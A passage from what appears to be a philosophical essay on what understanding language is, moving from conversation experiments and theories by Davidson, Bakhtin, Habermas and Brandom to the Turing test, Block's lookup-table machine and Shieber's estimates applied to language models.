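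To test whether the overhearers had run out of time, Schober and Clark let some of them stop and start the tape whenever they liked, but this didn't help. Catchpole points out that handling the cassette player might have distracted these listeners enough to cancel out the benefit. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that taking part helps. A matcher can keep the conversation going until she has found the figure, but an overhearer can't extend it if the matcher finds the figure first.

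Clark and Krych (2004) found a similar benefit when one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs worked much more slowly when the director couldn't see what the builder was doing, and they made many more errors when the builder had only a recording of the instructions. Taking part may also help people remember what was said. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 people recalled 60 conversations, and overhearers remembered significantly less than participants after a short delay.

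But overhearers understand a great deal. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed people single rounds, in random order, from transcripts of other people's tangram games played over text chat. In one experiment, the readers picked the right figure out of twelve 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. They found a description easier if it resembled the ones other groups had used. CLIP, an AI model trained to match pictures with captions, picked the right figure 31% of the time from the describers' messages alone. This rose to 55% when the researchers trained a small network to interpret its output.

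Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue. She suggested that one reason is that two people often describe a figure in two ways, so a listener who can make nothing of "the chicken" may still recognize "the ice skater". Some of the benefit of a conversation therefore reaches people who take no part in it. This fits the claim that interaction helps to produce understanding, but it is a problem for the view that only the participants share in that understanding.

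### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that understanding depends on other people in a more basic way. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991) and *The Second Person* (1992), he asked what makes a person's words and thoughts be about one thing rather than another.

Suppose a child says "train" whenever a train comes in. She is responding to the train, but also to the light it reflects and to the pattern of stimulation on her retinas. All of these are present each time, so her responses alone don't settle which one the word is about. Now suppose her mother is on the platform too, and responds both to trains and to what the child says. If we trace the causes of the child's response and the mother's, the two lines meet at the train, not at anyone's retina. The connection between mother and child completes a triangle with the train, and Davidson called this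 arrangement triangulation.

He also argued that nobody can have beliefs without grasping that they might be false, and that people get this idea by comparing their responses with someone else's. If the child says "train" when a bus goes past and her mother doesn't, the difference makes it possible to think that one of them is wrong.

This addresses a problem that Kripke's sceptic raised for the ability account, which needs a standard of success that the learner's own dispositions don't supply. But triangulation doesn't settle the standard completely. The two lines also meet at the front of the train and at a large moving object, and mother and child might make the same mistake. It also isn't obvious that the second line has to come from another person, since a child who sees and touches a stone has two lines that meet at it. Davidson could reply that this wouldn't give her the idea of being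 mistaken. Tyler Burge, one of his critics, thinks that animals and small infants can perceive objects as they are without that idea.

Davidson's claim is much stronger than Schober and Clark's, because on his view someone who had never interacted with anybody would understand nothing. He thinks that interaction produces understanding, but not that understanding is a property of the interaction. Once a child has learned to talk and read, she can understand a notice when she is alone, and the understanding is her own.

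### Participatory sense-making

In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo come closer to the strongest claim. They are enactivists, who hold that living things make sense of the world by acting in it and adjusting to what happens, rather than by building a picture of it first. They think an interaction between two people can sustain itself in ways that neither intends. If two people meet in a narrow corridor, for example, they may both step to the left, then both step to the right. Each is trying to end the encounter, but their attempts keep it going. De Jaegher and Di Paolo think interaction can similarly let two people make sense of things in new ways that neither could have reached alone.

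In *Can Social Interaction Constitute Social Cognition?* (2010), Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher distinguish three roles that interaction might play when people make sense of each other. It might affect how they do this, be necessary for it, or be part of the process itself. The paper argues that interaction is sometimes part of the process.

One of their best examples is an experiment that Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009 as *Perceptual Interactions in a Minimalist Virtual Environment*. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along the same virtual line and felt a touch on the finger whenever their cursor met something. This could be the other person's cursor, a "shadow" that followed that cursor at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. All three felt the same. The participants had to click when they thought they had met the other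 person.

About 66% of participants' clicks came after meeting the other person, 23% after meeting the shadow and 11% after meeting the still object. Yet after a given touch, they were about as likely to click for the shadow as for the person. They got it right mainly because they met each other more often. When two cursors cross, both people feel a touch and turn back, so they keep crossing. When someone meets a shadow, they turn back, but the other person has felt nothing and moves away.

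The pair did something that neither person did separately, and to that extent De Jaegher and Di Paolo are right. It is less clear that the pair *understood* anything, because neither participant could tell the other person from the shadow by a single touch, and there was nobody else who could have understood. The corridor example has the same limitation, since it shows that an interaction can continue by itself, but so can a misunderstanding.

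### The reader, the eavesdropper and the contented pair

The traveller read the station notice alone. No one took a next turn, and whoever put the notice up had gone home. If understanding were a property of interactions, she would not have understood it until she rang her husband.

One reply is that reading depends on conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, treat conversation as the primary use of language and uses such as novels and newspapers as derivative. Schegloff, in *Issues of relevance for discourse analysis*, argues that grammar itself is partly an adaptation to taking turns in conversation. Both may be right about where the ability to read comes from, but people can learn an ability with someone's help and later use it alone, as most do with riding a bicycle.

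Another reply is that a reader has a conversation with herself. Linell, who builds on Bakhtin, extends "dialogue" to cover private thinking and imagining, though he also says that people often use the word metaphorically. Readers do sometimes question and answer themselves. But if all thinking counts as dialogue, "understanding needs dialogue" means little more than "understanding needs thought".

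Overhearers do worse than participants on average, but some do understand, which the strongest claim rules out. Suppose a colleague of the traveller can hear both sides of the phone call and knows that she always takes the 7:40 in the morning. As soon as her husband offers to pick her up at night, the colleague realises that the husband has misunderstood. The colleague understands her remark and her husband doesn't, though the colleague has contributed nothing to the conversation and the couple may not know that he is listening.

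The opposite case is just as damaging. Two tourists with a little English look at the board, and both think that "Saturdays" means Sundays. One says, "So no train on the day after tomorrow." The other says, "No, but tomorrow is fine." They nod and arrange to meet at half past seven. Each has shown how he took the notice and the other has accepted it, so their conversation meets Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion. They have understood each other even though both have misunderstood the notice.

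Two people can also misunderstand each other without realising it. If the traveller says "next Saturday" and means tomorrow, while her friend thinks she means the Saturday after, they can agree on a time and a platform and hang up without noticing the difference. Linell thinks that people usually share their understandings only in part, and that "coordination", a term he takes from Eugene Matusov, describes conversation better than "shared understanding". But the traveller and her friend also seemed well coordinated until only one of them turned up at the platform.

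A defender of the strongest claim can say that the interaction isn't over. On Saturday the tourists will find that there is no train, or the friend will get an angry call, and the misunderstanding will come to light. Misunderstandings often do come to light later. In one of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, a man asks who "evaluates" a property, is told that the surveyor does, and replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". Until then, the answer had seemed to establish that his question had been understood. His correction made the answer a step in getting the question understood. What an utterance counts as in a conversation can therefore depend on what people do later.

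But whether someone understood it does not depend on that in the same way. The man said "no" because the other person had already misunderstood him. It would still have been a misunderstanding if he had been interrupted before he could object, though neither of them might ever have discovered it.

Some of what we call understandings belong to two people together. If the traveller and her husband have an understanding that he drives her to work on Saturdays, it makes no sense to say that only one of them has it. But each of them can understand or misunderstand its terms. If she thinks it applies on bank holidays and he thinks it doesn't, they may not find out that they disagree until a bank holiday comes.

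## Understanding as readiness to reply

Even if the traveller and her husband each understand a remark separately, conversation may matter in another way, because perhaps a person understands a remark, or a notice she reads alone, by being ready to answer it. Two Soviet writers proposed this view, and later philosophers have tried to say what kind of answer understanding requires.

### Answering words

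In *Marxism and the Philosophy of Language* (1929), Volosinov argued that real understanding is already the beginning of a response. As we listen, he thought, we form "answering words" of our own to the speaker's words, and the more of them there are and the more weight they carry, the deeper our understanding. According to Volosinov, linguists had instead modeled all understanding on a scholar deciphering an inscription in a dead language, who can't reply to whoever carved it. They imagined a listener who takes in what the words mean and does nothing more.

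When the traveller reads that the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays, her answering words might be "Then I'll be late for work", "Who could give me a lift?" and "Why only Saturdays?" The man who reads the notice through his phone instead gets an equivalent in his own language for each English word. Volosinov says people look for such equivalents only when the language is foreign to them.

Volosinov thought understanding took more than finding equivalents for words, because he distinguished an utterance's *meaning* from its *theme*, the significance of the whole utterance on a particular occasion. The question "What time is it?" has the same meaning whenever someone asks it, but its theme is different each time. A passenger may want to know whether he has missed his train, while a host may be hinting that his guests should go home. He believed only an active listener could grasp the theme. He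 quotes Dostoevsky's story of walking alongside six drunken workmen who conducted an entire argument with one obscene noun. One man used it to dismiss a point, another to doubt the dismissal, and a third to abuse the first. A foreigner with a dictionary would have understood almost nothing, but Dostoevsky reports that the men understood one another perfectly.

But Dostoevsky followed the argument too, and he didn't join in. His story shows that a listener has to grasp more than the dictionary meanings of the words, but not that he grasps it by answering. Volosinov could say that Dostoevsky answered in "inner speech", where a listener comments on what he hears and prepares a retort. Perhaps he did, but people can also prepare retorts to something nobody said. The two tourists who thought "Saturdays" meant Sundays had plenty of answering words, and so would a retired signalman who heard the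 traveller's remark and talked for forty minutes about the loss of the evening train.

The answering words therefore have to fit what the speaker said, and Volosinov says little about what makes them fit. He compares meaning to an electric spark, which appears only when someone connects two terminals, and he doesn't locate it in the word, the speaker or the listener. He accepts that words have a stable meaning that repeats from one use to the next, which would rule out taking Saturdays for Sundays, but he regards this stable meaning as only a potential for meaning something.

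### Late and silent replies

Mikhail Bakhtin, whose circle included Volosinov, made a similar claim in more detail. In an essay from the early 1950s, published in English in *Speech Genres and Other Late Essays* (1986), he says that a listener agrees or disagrees with what she hears, adds to it, applies it, or prepares to carry it out, and she may start doing so at the speaker's first word. The passive listener in linguistics textbooks is an abstraction, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for a real person. Speakers don't want a passive listener either. Whoever put up the station notice wanted the traveller to make other arrangements for Saturday, not merely to have the same thought he had.

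Bakhtin allows replies to be silent or delayed. A soldier can answer an order by carrying it out. A reader may answer a poem only inwardly, or answer a long book years later in something she says or does. So the traveller responds to the notice by turning off her alarm, even if she never mentions it to anyone.

Bakhtin also uses responses to distinguish utterances from sentences. He says the first test of whether an utterance is complete is whether someone can respond to it. A sentence considered only as language has no author to agree with and requires no response. If a teacher writes "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays" on the blackboard to illustrate the present tense, a pupil can understand the sentence, but it would be odd for the pupil to object that the train does run. Bakhtin's claim is therefore best taken as being about understanding utterances, not about everything people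 call understanding.

The view has a problem even as a claim about utterances. Bakhtin says that what we actively understand will sooner or later find a response in our speech or behaviour, but the traveller could understand the notice and die before responding to it. One can save the prediction by counting slighter things as responses. On Petrilli's (2016) reading in *The Bakhtinian revolution and the i-other relation*, nobody can avoid involvement with other people's words, because even rejecting them is a form of involvement. But if ignoring the notice counts as responding to it, then the man who reads no English has also responded, without understanding it.

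Bakhtin's wording also counts against him. He describes a listener who understands what the words mean and *simultaneously* takes an attitude towards them, and he speaks of an order that someone has "understood and accepted for execution". This sounds as if the response is separate from understanding and accompanies or follows it. He would answer that bare understanding is only one aspect of a larger whole, and that we separate it out only in theory. But people sometimes have that aspect with very little of the rest. A man who never travels by train may read the notice while sheltering from the rain and understand it perfectly well without caring whether it is true.

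### Who decides whether a reply is good enough?

In school, a teacher usually judges whether a pupil has understood by whether she agrees with the pupil's answer. Matusov (2015), in *Comprehension*, draws on Bakhtin to argue against defining comprehension as agreement, by which he means agreement about what a text says rather than agreement with its message. Many Estonian students in Soviet times did not believe their textbook's claim that Estonia had joined the Soviet Union voluntarily, but they could still pass their history exams because they and their examiners agreed about what the textbook said.

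Matusov criticizes two views of understanding. On the view he calls "fundamentalist", a text carries a fixed message, and a reader understands the text if she recovers the message the author put in it. For example, a teacher asks when the Second World War started, a student says 1 September 1939, and the teacher says that this is correct. On the "constructivist" view, the reader may draw a conclusion that is new even to the author, and she has understood the text if the author accepts her conclusion as legitimate. Here a student might answer that it depends on which country you ask, and the teacher might call this a good point.

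Matusov argues that both views assume minds can be transparent to one another. Fundamentalists think that two people can share the same content, and constructivists think that they can share the same rules for drawing conclusions. Matusov holds that minds are always opaque to one another, though never completely. He says two people's minds may sometimes coincide, but we can't know when, just as we can't know when a broken clock is right. In his view, people who agree have, for practical reasons, stopped looking into their differences. He also objects on ethical grounds that if I could understand you completely, I would have no further need of you. He thinks that seeing people this way leads in the extreme to totalitarianism.

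The clock example supports his opponents' view more than his own. A broken clock is right twice a day whether or not anyone knows it. Likewise, two people may take a remark in exactly the same way even if neither can ever be certain of it. Opacity limits our evidence about other people's comprehension, but it doesn't determine what comprehension is. The ethical objection seems to be about understanding people rather than their words. The traveller can understand everything the stationmaster wrote on the board without understanding him any better.

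Matusov replaces agreement with a judgment by the author. On this view, a reader understands me if I accept her reply as legitimate, given my questions, my interests and my relationship with her. No criterion fully settles this in advance, and I may change my mind. Some signs come with stricter rules. A stop sign requires drivers to stop, but even then a court may have to decide whether a particular car did. The train notice is close to a stop sign, since standing on the platform at 7:40 on a Saturday would rarely be a legitimate response to it.

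Matusov's main example comes from a study by Tyrone Howard. A teacher read her first-grade class a folk tale about six spider brothers who rescue their father, and asked which spider was their favourite. A boy he calls Mike chose Softy, because he was soft and the others needed him. Another boy, Jamal, said he liked three or four of them because they reminded him of people. See Trouble was like Durrell, who always seems to know when something is about to happen. Thirsty was like his sister Dana, who gets everybody on her side and once threw a bottle at their brother. Nearly all of Matusov's trainee teachers thought Mike was more advanced, and some suspected that Jamal had an attention disorder. Matusov then told them to imagine sitting next to Jamal at a family dinner and to think of questions they really wanted to ask him. They thought of dozens, including how Durrell stays out of trouble.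 Afterwards many admitted that they had no idea what Mike felt or thought about the book.

The exercise shows how easily a teacher can undervalue an unexpected reply. But one of the trainees' questions was why Dana reminded Jamal of Thirsty, the river-drinking spider in the book. Jamal may have been making a clever comparison, or he may have mixed up the spiders. He also seems to have used "trouble" for what happens to naughty children, whereas the character See Trouble notices that his father is in danger. Matusov welcomes the two senses as a start for further conversation, but they might also be a sign that Jamal had misunderstood part of the story. Whether he misunderstood it depends on the story and on what he made of it, and a teacher could find his reply fascinating either way.

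Matusov calls misunderstanding primary over understanding, but his definition makes it hard for an author to be wrong about whether she has been understood. The friend who took the traveller's "next Saturday" to mean the week after might say "Lovely, see you at half past seven", and she would accept this as a legitimate reply. By the definition, he understands her tonight but no longer counts as having understood her once he fails to turn up. Matusov also describes an author who refuses in advance to accept any reply from non-scientists. He calls this a rigid regime, but under his definition we cannot tell the author that some of those readers understood. And an author who approves a reply has agreed that it is a good one, so Matusov's alternative is closer to the constructivist view than he suggests.

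### Reasons for saying yes or no

Perhaps a reply is fitting because of its connection with reasons, if the author's approval doesn't make it so. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that we understand an utterance when we know what would make it acceptable. This widens the traditional slogan that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true, because a hearer can reject a remark for reasons other than falsehood. In Habermas's example, a professor asks a student in his seminar to bring him a glass of water. She could object that the nearest tap is too far away, that the professor has no right to treat her as an employee, or that he only wants to make her look bad in front of the others. The first objection concerns the facts, the second what is right, and the third the professor's sincerity. She needn't raise any of these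 objections to understand the request, but she has to know what could count for or against it in each of these ways.

On this view, the traveller understands the notice if she knows that a 7:40 train on a Saturday morning would prove it wrong, that it has authority only if the railway put it up, and that it could be a practical joke. She needn't have checked any of this. One might object that people understand many statements with no idea how to justify them. "Caesar sneezed on the day he crossed the Rubicon" is easy to understand, though nobody now could have good grounds for accepting or rejecting it. Habermas can reply that we know what sort of grounds there might have been, such as the word of a soldier who was there.

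Habermas has more difficulty with a bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" The cashier understands the order without supposing that the robber has a right to give it. Habermas at first put such orders in a separate category, resting on power instead of reasons. This fits his older distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, between choosing effective means to an end and coordinating with other people through shared norms. But a pupil who hears "Hands up!" from a gym teacher seems to understand the words in much the same way as the cashier. It would be strange if an account of understanding needed different explanations for the two.

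Robert Brandom holds that mastering the moves in mathematics is understanding it, and in *Making It Explicit* (1994) he applies the same idea to claims. A person who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others may ask him to justify it. Understanding the claim means keeping track of what it commits him to, what would entitle him to it, and what it rules out. Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things as reliably as any person does. But the parrot doesn't treat this as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green", so Brandom concludes that it has no concept of red.

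Suppose that on a Friday a clerk tells the traveller that the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays. She will hold him to the claim that there is no 7:40 tomorrow, and she will protest if he then tries to sell her a ticket for it, but she won't hold him to anything about Sundays. She keeps one score for what the clerk is committed to and another for what she accepts herself, so she can understand him without believing him. This is an advantage over Veltman's update rules, which describe only what happens if she accepts the sentence. The historian of Nazism can likewise keep track of the pamphlet author's commitments without taking on any of them.

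What a claim commits someone to depends on what else is true. A teacher who knows that the 7:40 is the school train will connect the notice with term dates, and most passengers won't. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have argued that if understanding depended on all such inferences, hardly any two people would ever understand a sentence in the same way. Brandom accepts that people keep different scores and says that communicating means being able to move between them. That seems true to life, but it leaves open which inferences the traveller must be able to draw. To understand the notice, the traveller must be able to infer "There is no 7:40 tomorrow" from it and "Tomorrow is Saturday", but may understand it completely without being able to work out that the school is shut.

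### One notice, five replies

The traveller could satisfy each of these accounts with a different reply to the notice.

| Account | A reply that would do | What makes it do |
|---|---|---|
| Volosinov | "Then I'll be late, unless my husband drives me." | She has answered with words of her own. |
| Bakhtin | She turns off her alarm and says nothing. | She has taken an attitude towards the notice and acted on it. |
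| Matusov | "Does that include Christmas Eve?" | The stationmaster accepts it as a legitimate question. |
| Habermas | "That board is two years old. Is it still true?" | She knows what would count against the notice. |
| Brandom | "Then don't sell me a ticket for tomorrow's 7:40." | She knows what the notice rules out. |

A person may be able to give some of these replies but not others. A boy of six who hears that there is no 7:40 train tomorrow may cheer and go back to bed. Bakhtin would call this a response, but the boy may have no idea what makes a notice worth believing. A lawyer on holiday could list everything the notice commits the railway to and have no interest in any of it. On Brandom's account he understands the notice about as well as anyone could, but on Volosinov's his understanding is shallow, because he has so few weighty words of his own to answer it with. It seems more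 natural to say that both the boy and the lawyer understood the notice, and that it matters more to the boy.

### Patients who cannot answer

The woman who never responds again after her stroke can't give any of the five replies. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Owen and colleagues (2006) described a real patient like her, a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident. Five months later she still showed no sign of responding to speech, and she met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which a patient is sometimes awake but appears to be aware of nothing. The researchers scanned her brain while asking her at some points to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain activity differed between the two tasks, and in each it looked like that of healthy volunteers doing the same thing.

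Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen and his colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full half-minute, until she heard the instruction to rest, whereas the automatic effect of a word soon fades. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) got one patient to use the two tasks as a code, one for yes and the other for no. He correctly answered five of six questions, such as whether his father had a particular name, although nobody had managed to get an answer from him at the bedside.

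A much larger study by Bodien and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, covered 353 adults with brain injuries. Of the 241 who gave no visible response to spoken commands, 60 (25%) nevertheless followed instructions during brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The same tests detected command-following in only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. Failing the tests therefore doesn't show that the other 181 unresponsive patients understood nothing. They may have been drowsy, or unable to keep up the mental effort for long enough.

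On Bakhtin's account, these patients did reply, because carrying out an instruction is a reply. In a late note that Petrilli quotes, he distinguished quietude, in which nothing makes a sound, from silence, in which somebody does not speak. The scans suggest that some patients who had seemed merely quiet were silent in his sense. But nobody would say that Owen's patient began to understand English when the scan began. If she understood people in the days before, she did so without any reply that we know of.

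There is less evidence of understanding by Habermas's and Brandom's standards. Imagining tennis on request doesn't show that a patient knows what would entitle the doctor to ask for it. But the man who said yes to one name and no to another showed a little of what Brandom requires, since he treated one answer as ruling out the other.

### A bonobo and a two-year-old

Kanzi, a bonobo at a research centre in Georgia, communicated by pointing at symbols on a keyboard. He could not speak, and he rarely combined more than two or three symbols. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, compared his responses to 660 spoken requests with those of Alia, a girl of about two. Many of the requests were too strange for either of them to get right out of habit. In many trials the speaker was out of sight, so her glances and gestures could not help them. Kanzi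 carried out about 72% of the requests correctly, and Alia about 66%. He responded differently to "Put the tomato in the oil" and "Put some oil in the tomato", so he was not just picking out the nouns.

However, similar scores can reflect different kinds of comprehension. In *Dendrophobia in Bonobo Comprehension of Spoken English* (2017), Robert Truswell reexamined the data on requests that joined two things with "and", such as fetching a ball and a shoe. Kanzi got only about a fifth of these right, while Alia got about two-thirds right. Kanzi often dealt with one object and ignored the other. Truswell concluded that Kanzi did not grasp how words combine into phrases. Another possible explanation is that Kanzi forgot one of the objects or lost interest after the first.

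Kanzi's case is compatible with an account that accepts actions as replies, but it is a problem for accounts that require reasons, because he neither gave nor asked for them. Alia can't have done much of that either. Anyone who says Kanzi understood none of the requests because he didn't exchange reasons has to say the same about a two-year-old who puts her shoes on when her mother tells her to. Brandom could reply that adults treat Alia as a beginner in the practice of giving reasons, and that she will grow into it. But this describes how people treat her and what she will be able to do later, whereas she already puts on the right shoes when asked.

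### Replies that need not come

A defender of the reply account can therefore say that the reply may be an action and that the person need only be ready to give it. Both concessions seem right, but they weaken the account somewhat.

If actions count as replies, the account has to exclude the ticket barrier and the porter who shakes his head. To do that, it must require, as with uptake, that a reply depend on what the words mean across a wide range of cases. It then explains the reply in terms of comprehension, or something very like it.

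If readiness to reply is enough for understanding, the reply account becomes dispositional. Saying that Owen's patient was ready to reply before anyone scanned her means that she would have replied if her injury had not prevented it. Her readiness is hard to distinguish from what MacKay called readiness, and the reply account has the same difficulty as the ability account with patients whose obstacle no one can remove.

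Volosinov might object that the inner reply really happens. Understanding would then be an event, a few words of inner speech, and a silent patient would understand if she produced them. But Wittgenstein's objections to treating understanding as a mental occurrence would apply again, since the traveller can read the notice and say nothing to herself. If we add that she would have had something to say if asked, the account is dispositional again.

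The reply account still adds something to a list of abilities such as acting on a notice, rewording it and drawing inferences from it, because it draws attention to a reader's readiness to question the notice or object to it. A clerk might copy out this new notice: "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays. On Saturdays it stops at all stations." He might then translate both sentences into German and pin up the result without thinking to ring head office. On either account, he probably hasn't understood what he copied. A reply theorist would say that he should have objected, and an ability theorist would say that he should have noticed the contradiction.

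## What replies can show: examinations, restatement and the Turing test

People usually judge understanding by asking questions and considering the replies. How much a good reply shows depends on who chose the question and what besides understanding could have produced the reply.

### From Descartes to the oral examination

In 1637 René Descartes claimed that no machine could ever reply as a person does. He imagined machines built to look exactly like people and proposed two tests for telling them apart from us. The first was conversation, and *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* quotes the passage describing it. Descartes allows that a machine might ask what we want when we touch it in one place and cry out when we touch it in another. But he says it could not arrange its words to answer whatever people say in front of it, "as men of the lowest grade of intellect can do". The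 second test was versatility, because a machine that did some things better than we do would still fail at others.

Descartes's reason was that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. Life presents so many different situations, he argued, that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for them all. This is a good argument against machines that work this way, but Descartes didn't foresee machines that apply one general procedure to many different inputs.

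The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar test in 1950, but he expected machines to do well at it. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already use a one-player version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

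He imagined such an examination of a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

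The question about Mr Pickwick makes sense only because of what the machine said just before, so it would be hard to prepare for. Suppose an examiner asks five questions from a fixed list. A candidate who gets hold of the list has to memorise five answers. If the examiner instead chooses each question after hearing the last answer, and each time might reasonably ask any of ten things, the candidate has to prepare for 100,000 examinations. An examiner who can ask follow-up questions can also pursue a suspicion. If the porter at the station shakes his head when she asks about tomorrow, she can ask about the day after.

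A fixed list of questions has to stay secret, but it lets examiners ask every candidate the same things. Examiners can also choose the questions with likely misunderstandings in mind, as in a keystone set (a few questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept would get entirely right).

The examiner's freedom to choose questions gives less assurance to people who weren't there. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) notes that a reader of the transcript can't tell whether the examiner deliberately kept to topics that the machine could handle. Shieber calls such a demonstration a "cooked demo". Readers are at a disadvantage even without cheating. In 2024, Ishika Rathi and colleagues found that people who only read transcripts of Turing tests were worse at spotting the machine than the interrogators who had asked the questions. Schober and Clark's overhearers were at a similar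 disadvantage with their tangrams.

### A table of every reply

An examiner has only the replies to go by, even if she chooses every question. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that the replies can't settle the matter, however good the questions are. He began with how easily judges are fooled. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranks "father" above "everybody" and asks what else comes to mind when you think of your father. If it finds no key word, it may return to something you said earlier, such as a remark about your boyfriend. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

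Because such a simple program can fool people, Block didn't want the nature of intelligence to depend on what a judge thinks. He considered the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. His machine with the gigantic table of replies, since nicknamed Blockhead, would have this capacity. A large team of programmers writes down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps basing those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When you respond, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

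Block was writing about intelligence, but one can make the same argument about understanding:

1. Suppose that understanding what people say is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever they say.
2. A machine could have this capacity by looking up every reply in a table.
3. Such a machine would not understand anything.
4. So understanding must depend partly on how the replies come about.

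Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it into that conversation. One might object that programmers are responsible for everything a computer does. Block replies that they could build a machine that learns and solves problems, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if we owe it to our parents.

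Blockhead also differs from the man who reads no English but has a bilingual friend speaking into his earpiece. That man passes on the replies of someone who understands English and has heard the questions, whereas no such person hears the questions put to Blockhead.

An ability theorist might look for something Blockhead can't do, such as continue a conversation once the hour is up. But Block points out that people can't go on for ever either, and that few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. The ability theorist might instead claim that Blockhead does understand something, but this is hard to believe once one knows how the machine works. A more promising reply is that nobody will ever meet a Blockhead.

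### How long the table could last

Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist because its table would be too big. He cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He adds that it might even be physically possible, for example if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible.

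Shieber takes up the practical question of how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover it. Each word of ordinary English carries about five bits of information, so each further word multiplies the number of conversations that the table has to allow for by about 2⁵, or 32. For an examiner who speaks 200 words a minute, the count grows like this:

| Words spoken | Time | Different things she could have said |
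|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 32 |
| 10 | 3 seconds | about 10¹⁵ |
| 133 | 40 seconds | about 10²⁰⁰ |
| 200 | 1 minute | about 10³⁰¹ |

Shieber then estimates how much the universe could store. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, about the smallest meaningful scale in current physics. That comes to about 10¹⁸⁴ bits for the part of the universe that could affect us, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that filled the universe would therefore run out of replies in well under a minute. He rejects Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter because current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides.

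In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowered the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time that signals take to cross the store, since a reply billions of light years away would arrive too late to use. He also calculated that a more realistic table, a mile in radius with a terabit (10¹² bits) in every cubic centimetre, would last for 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about nineteen words.

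That isn't quite enough, because a small table could produce the replies if its makers happened to store the one conversation that took place. Shieber therefore needs to draw a conclusion about all the conversations an examiner might have tried from the ones she did try. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, the red part is unlikely to be small. Suppose an examiner picks *k* lines of questioning at random, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. If it could reply sensibly to less than half of all possible lines of questioning, the probability of a result this good would be below e^(−*k*/16). For *k* = 100 this is about 1 in 500, and for *k* = 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

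This is convincing about tables. But real examiners don't choose their questions at random, and one who makes small talk asks only a tiny fraction of the questions she could. Block himself suggested that a machine with a modest table and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people.

Block and Shieber are mostly answering different questions. If Blockhead is even logically possible and would not understand, then understanding isn't simply the capacity to reply sensibly. Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible, but denies that this gives an examiner any reason to suspect that the machine in front of her works that way.

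The same arithmetic applies to language models. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits in the common 16-bit format. Even if a reply needed only one bit, a table of that size could cover every question of eight words, but not every question of nine. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say that people who deny language models any understanding in effect treat them as approximations of Blockhead. A model isn't a complete table, but it could still depend on a mixture of memorised passages and shallow statistical patterns, and a handful of good replies won't rule that out. Beckmann and Queloz therefore turn to evidence from inside the models.

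Blockhead is a problem for any account on which the right pattern of responses is enough for understanding, however that pattern is produced. That includes a purely behavioural version of the ability account and the view that understanding is readiness to reply. It also includes the view that to understand is to be changed by what words mean, unless that view includes a condition on how the change happens. If you tell Blockhead that the 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays, its later replies will reflect this. It also rules out possibilities, though these are possible conversations rather than possible timetables. Someone who thinks understanding requires a mental model or conscious experience can say that Blockhead has neither.

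### The Chinese room

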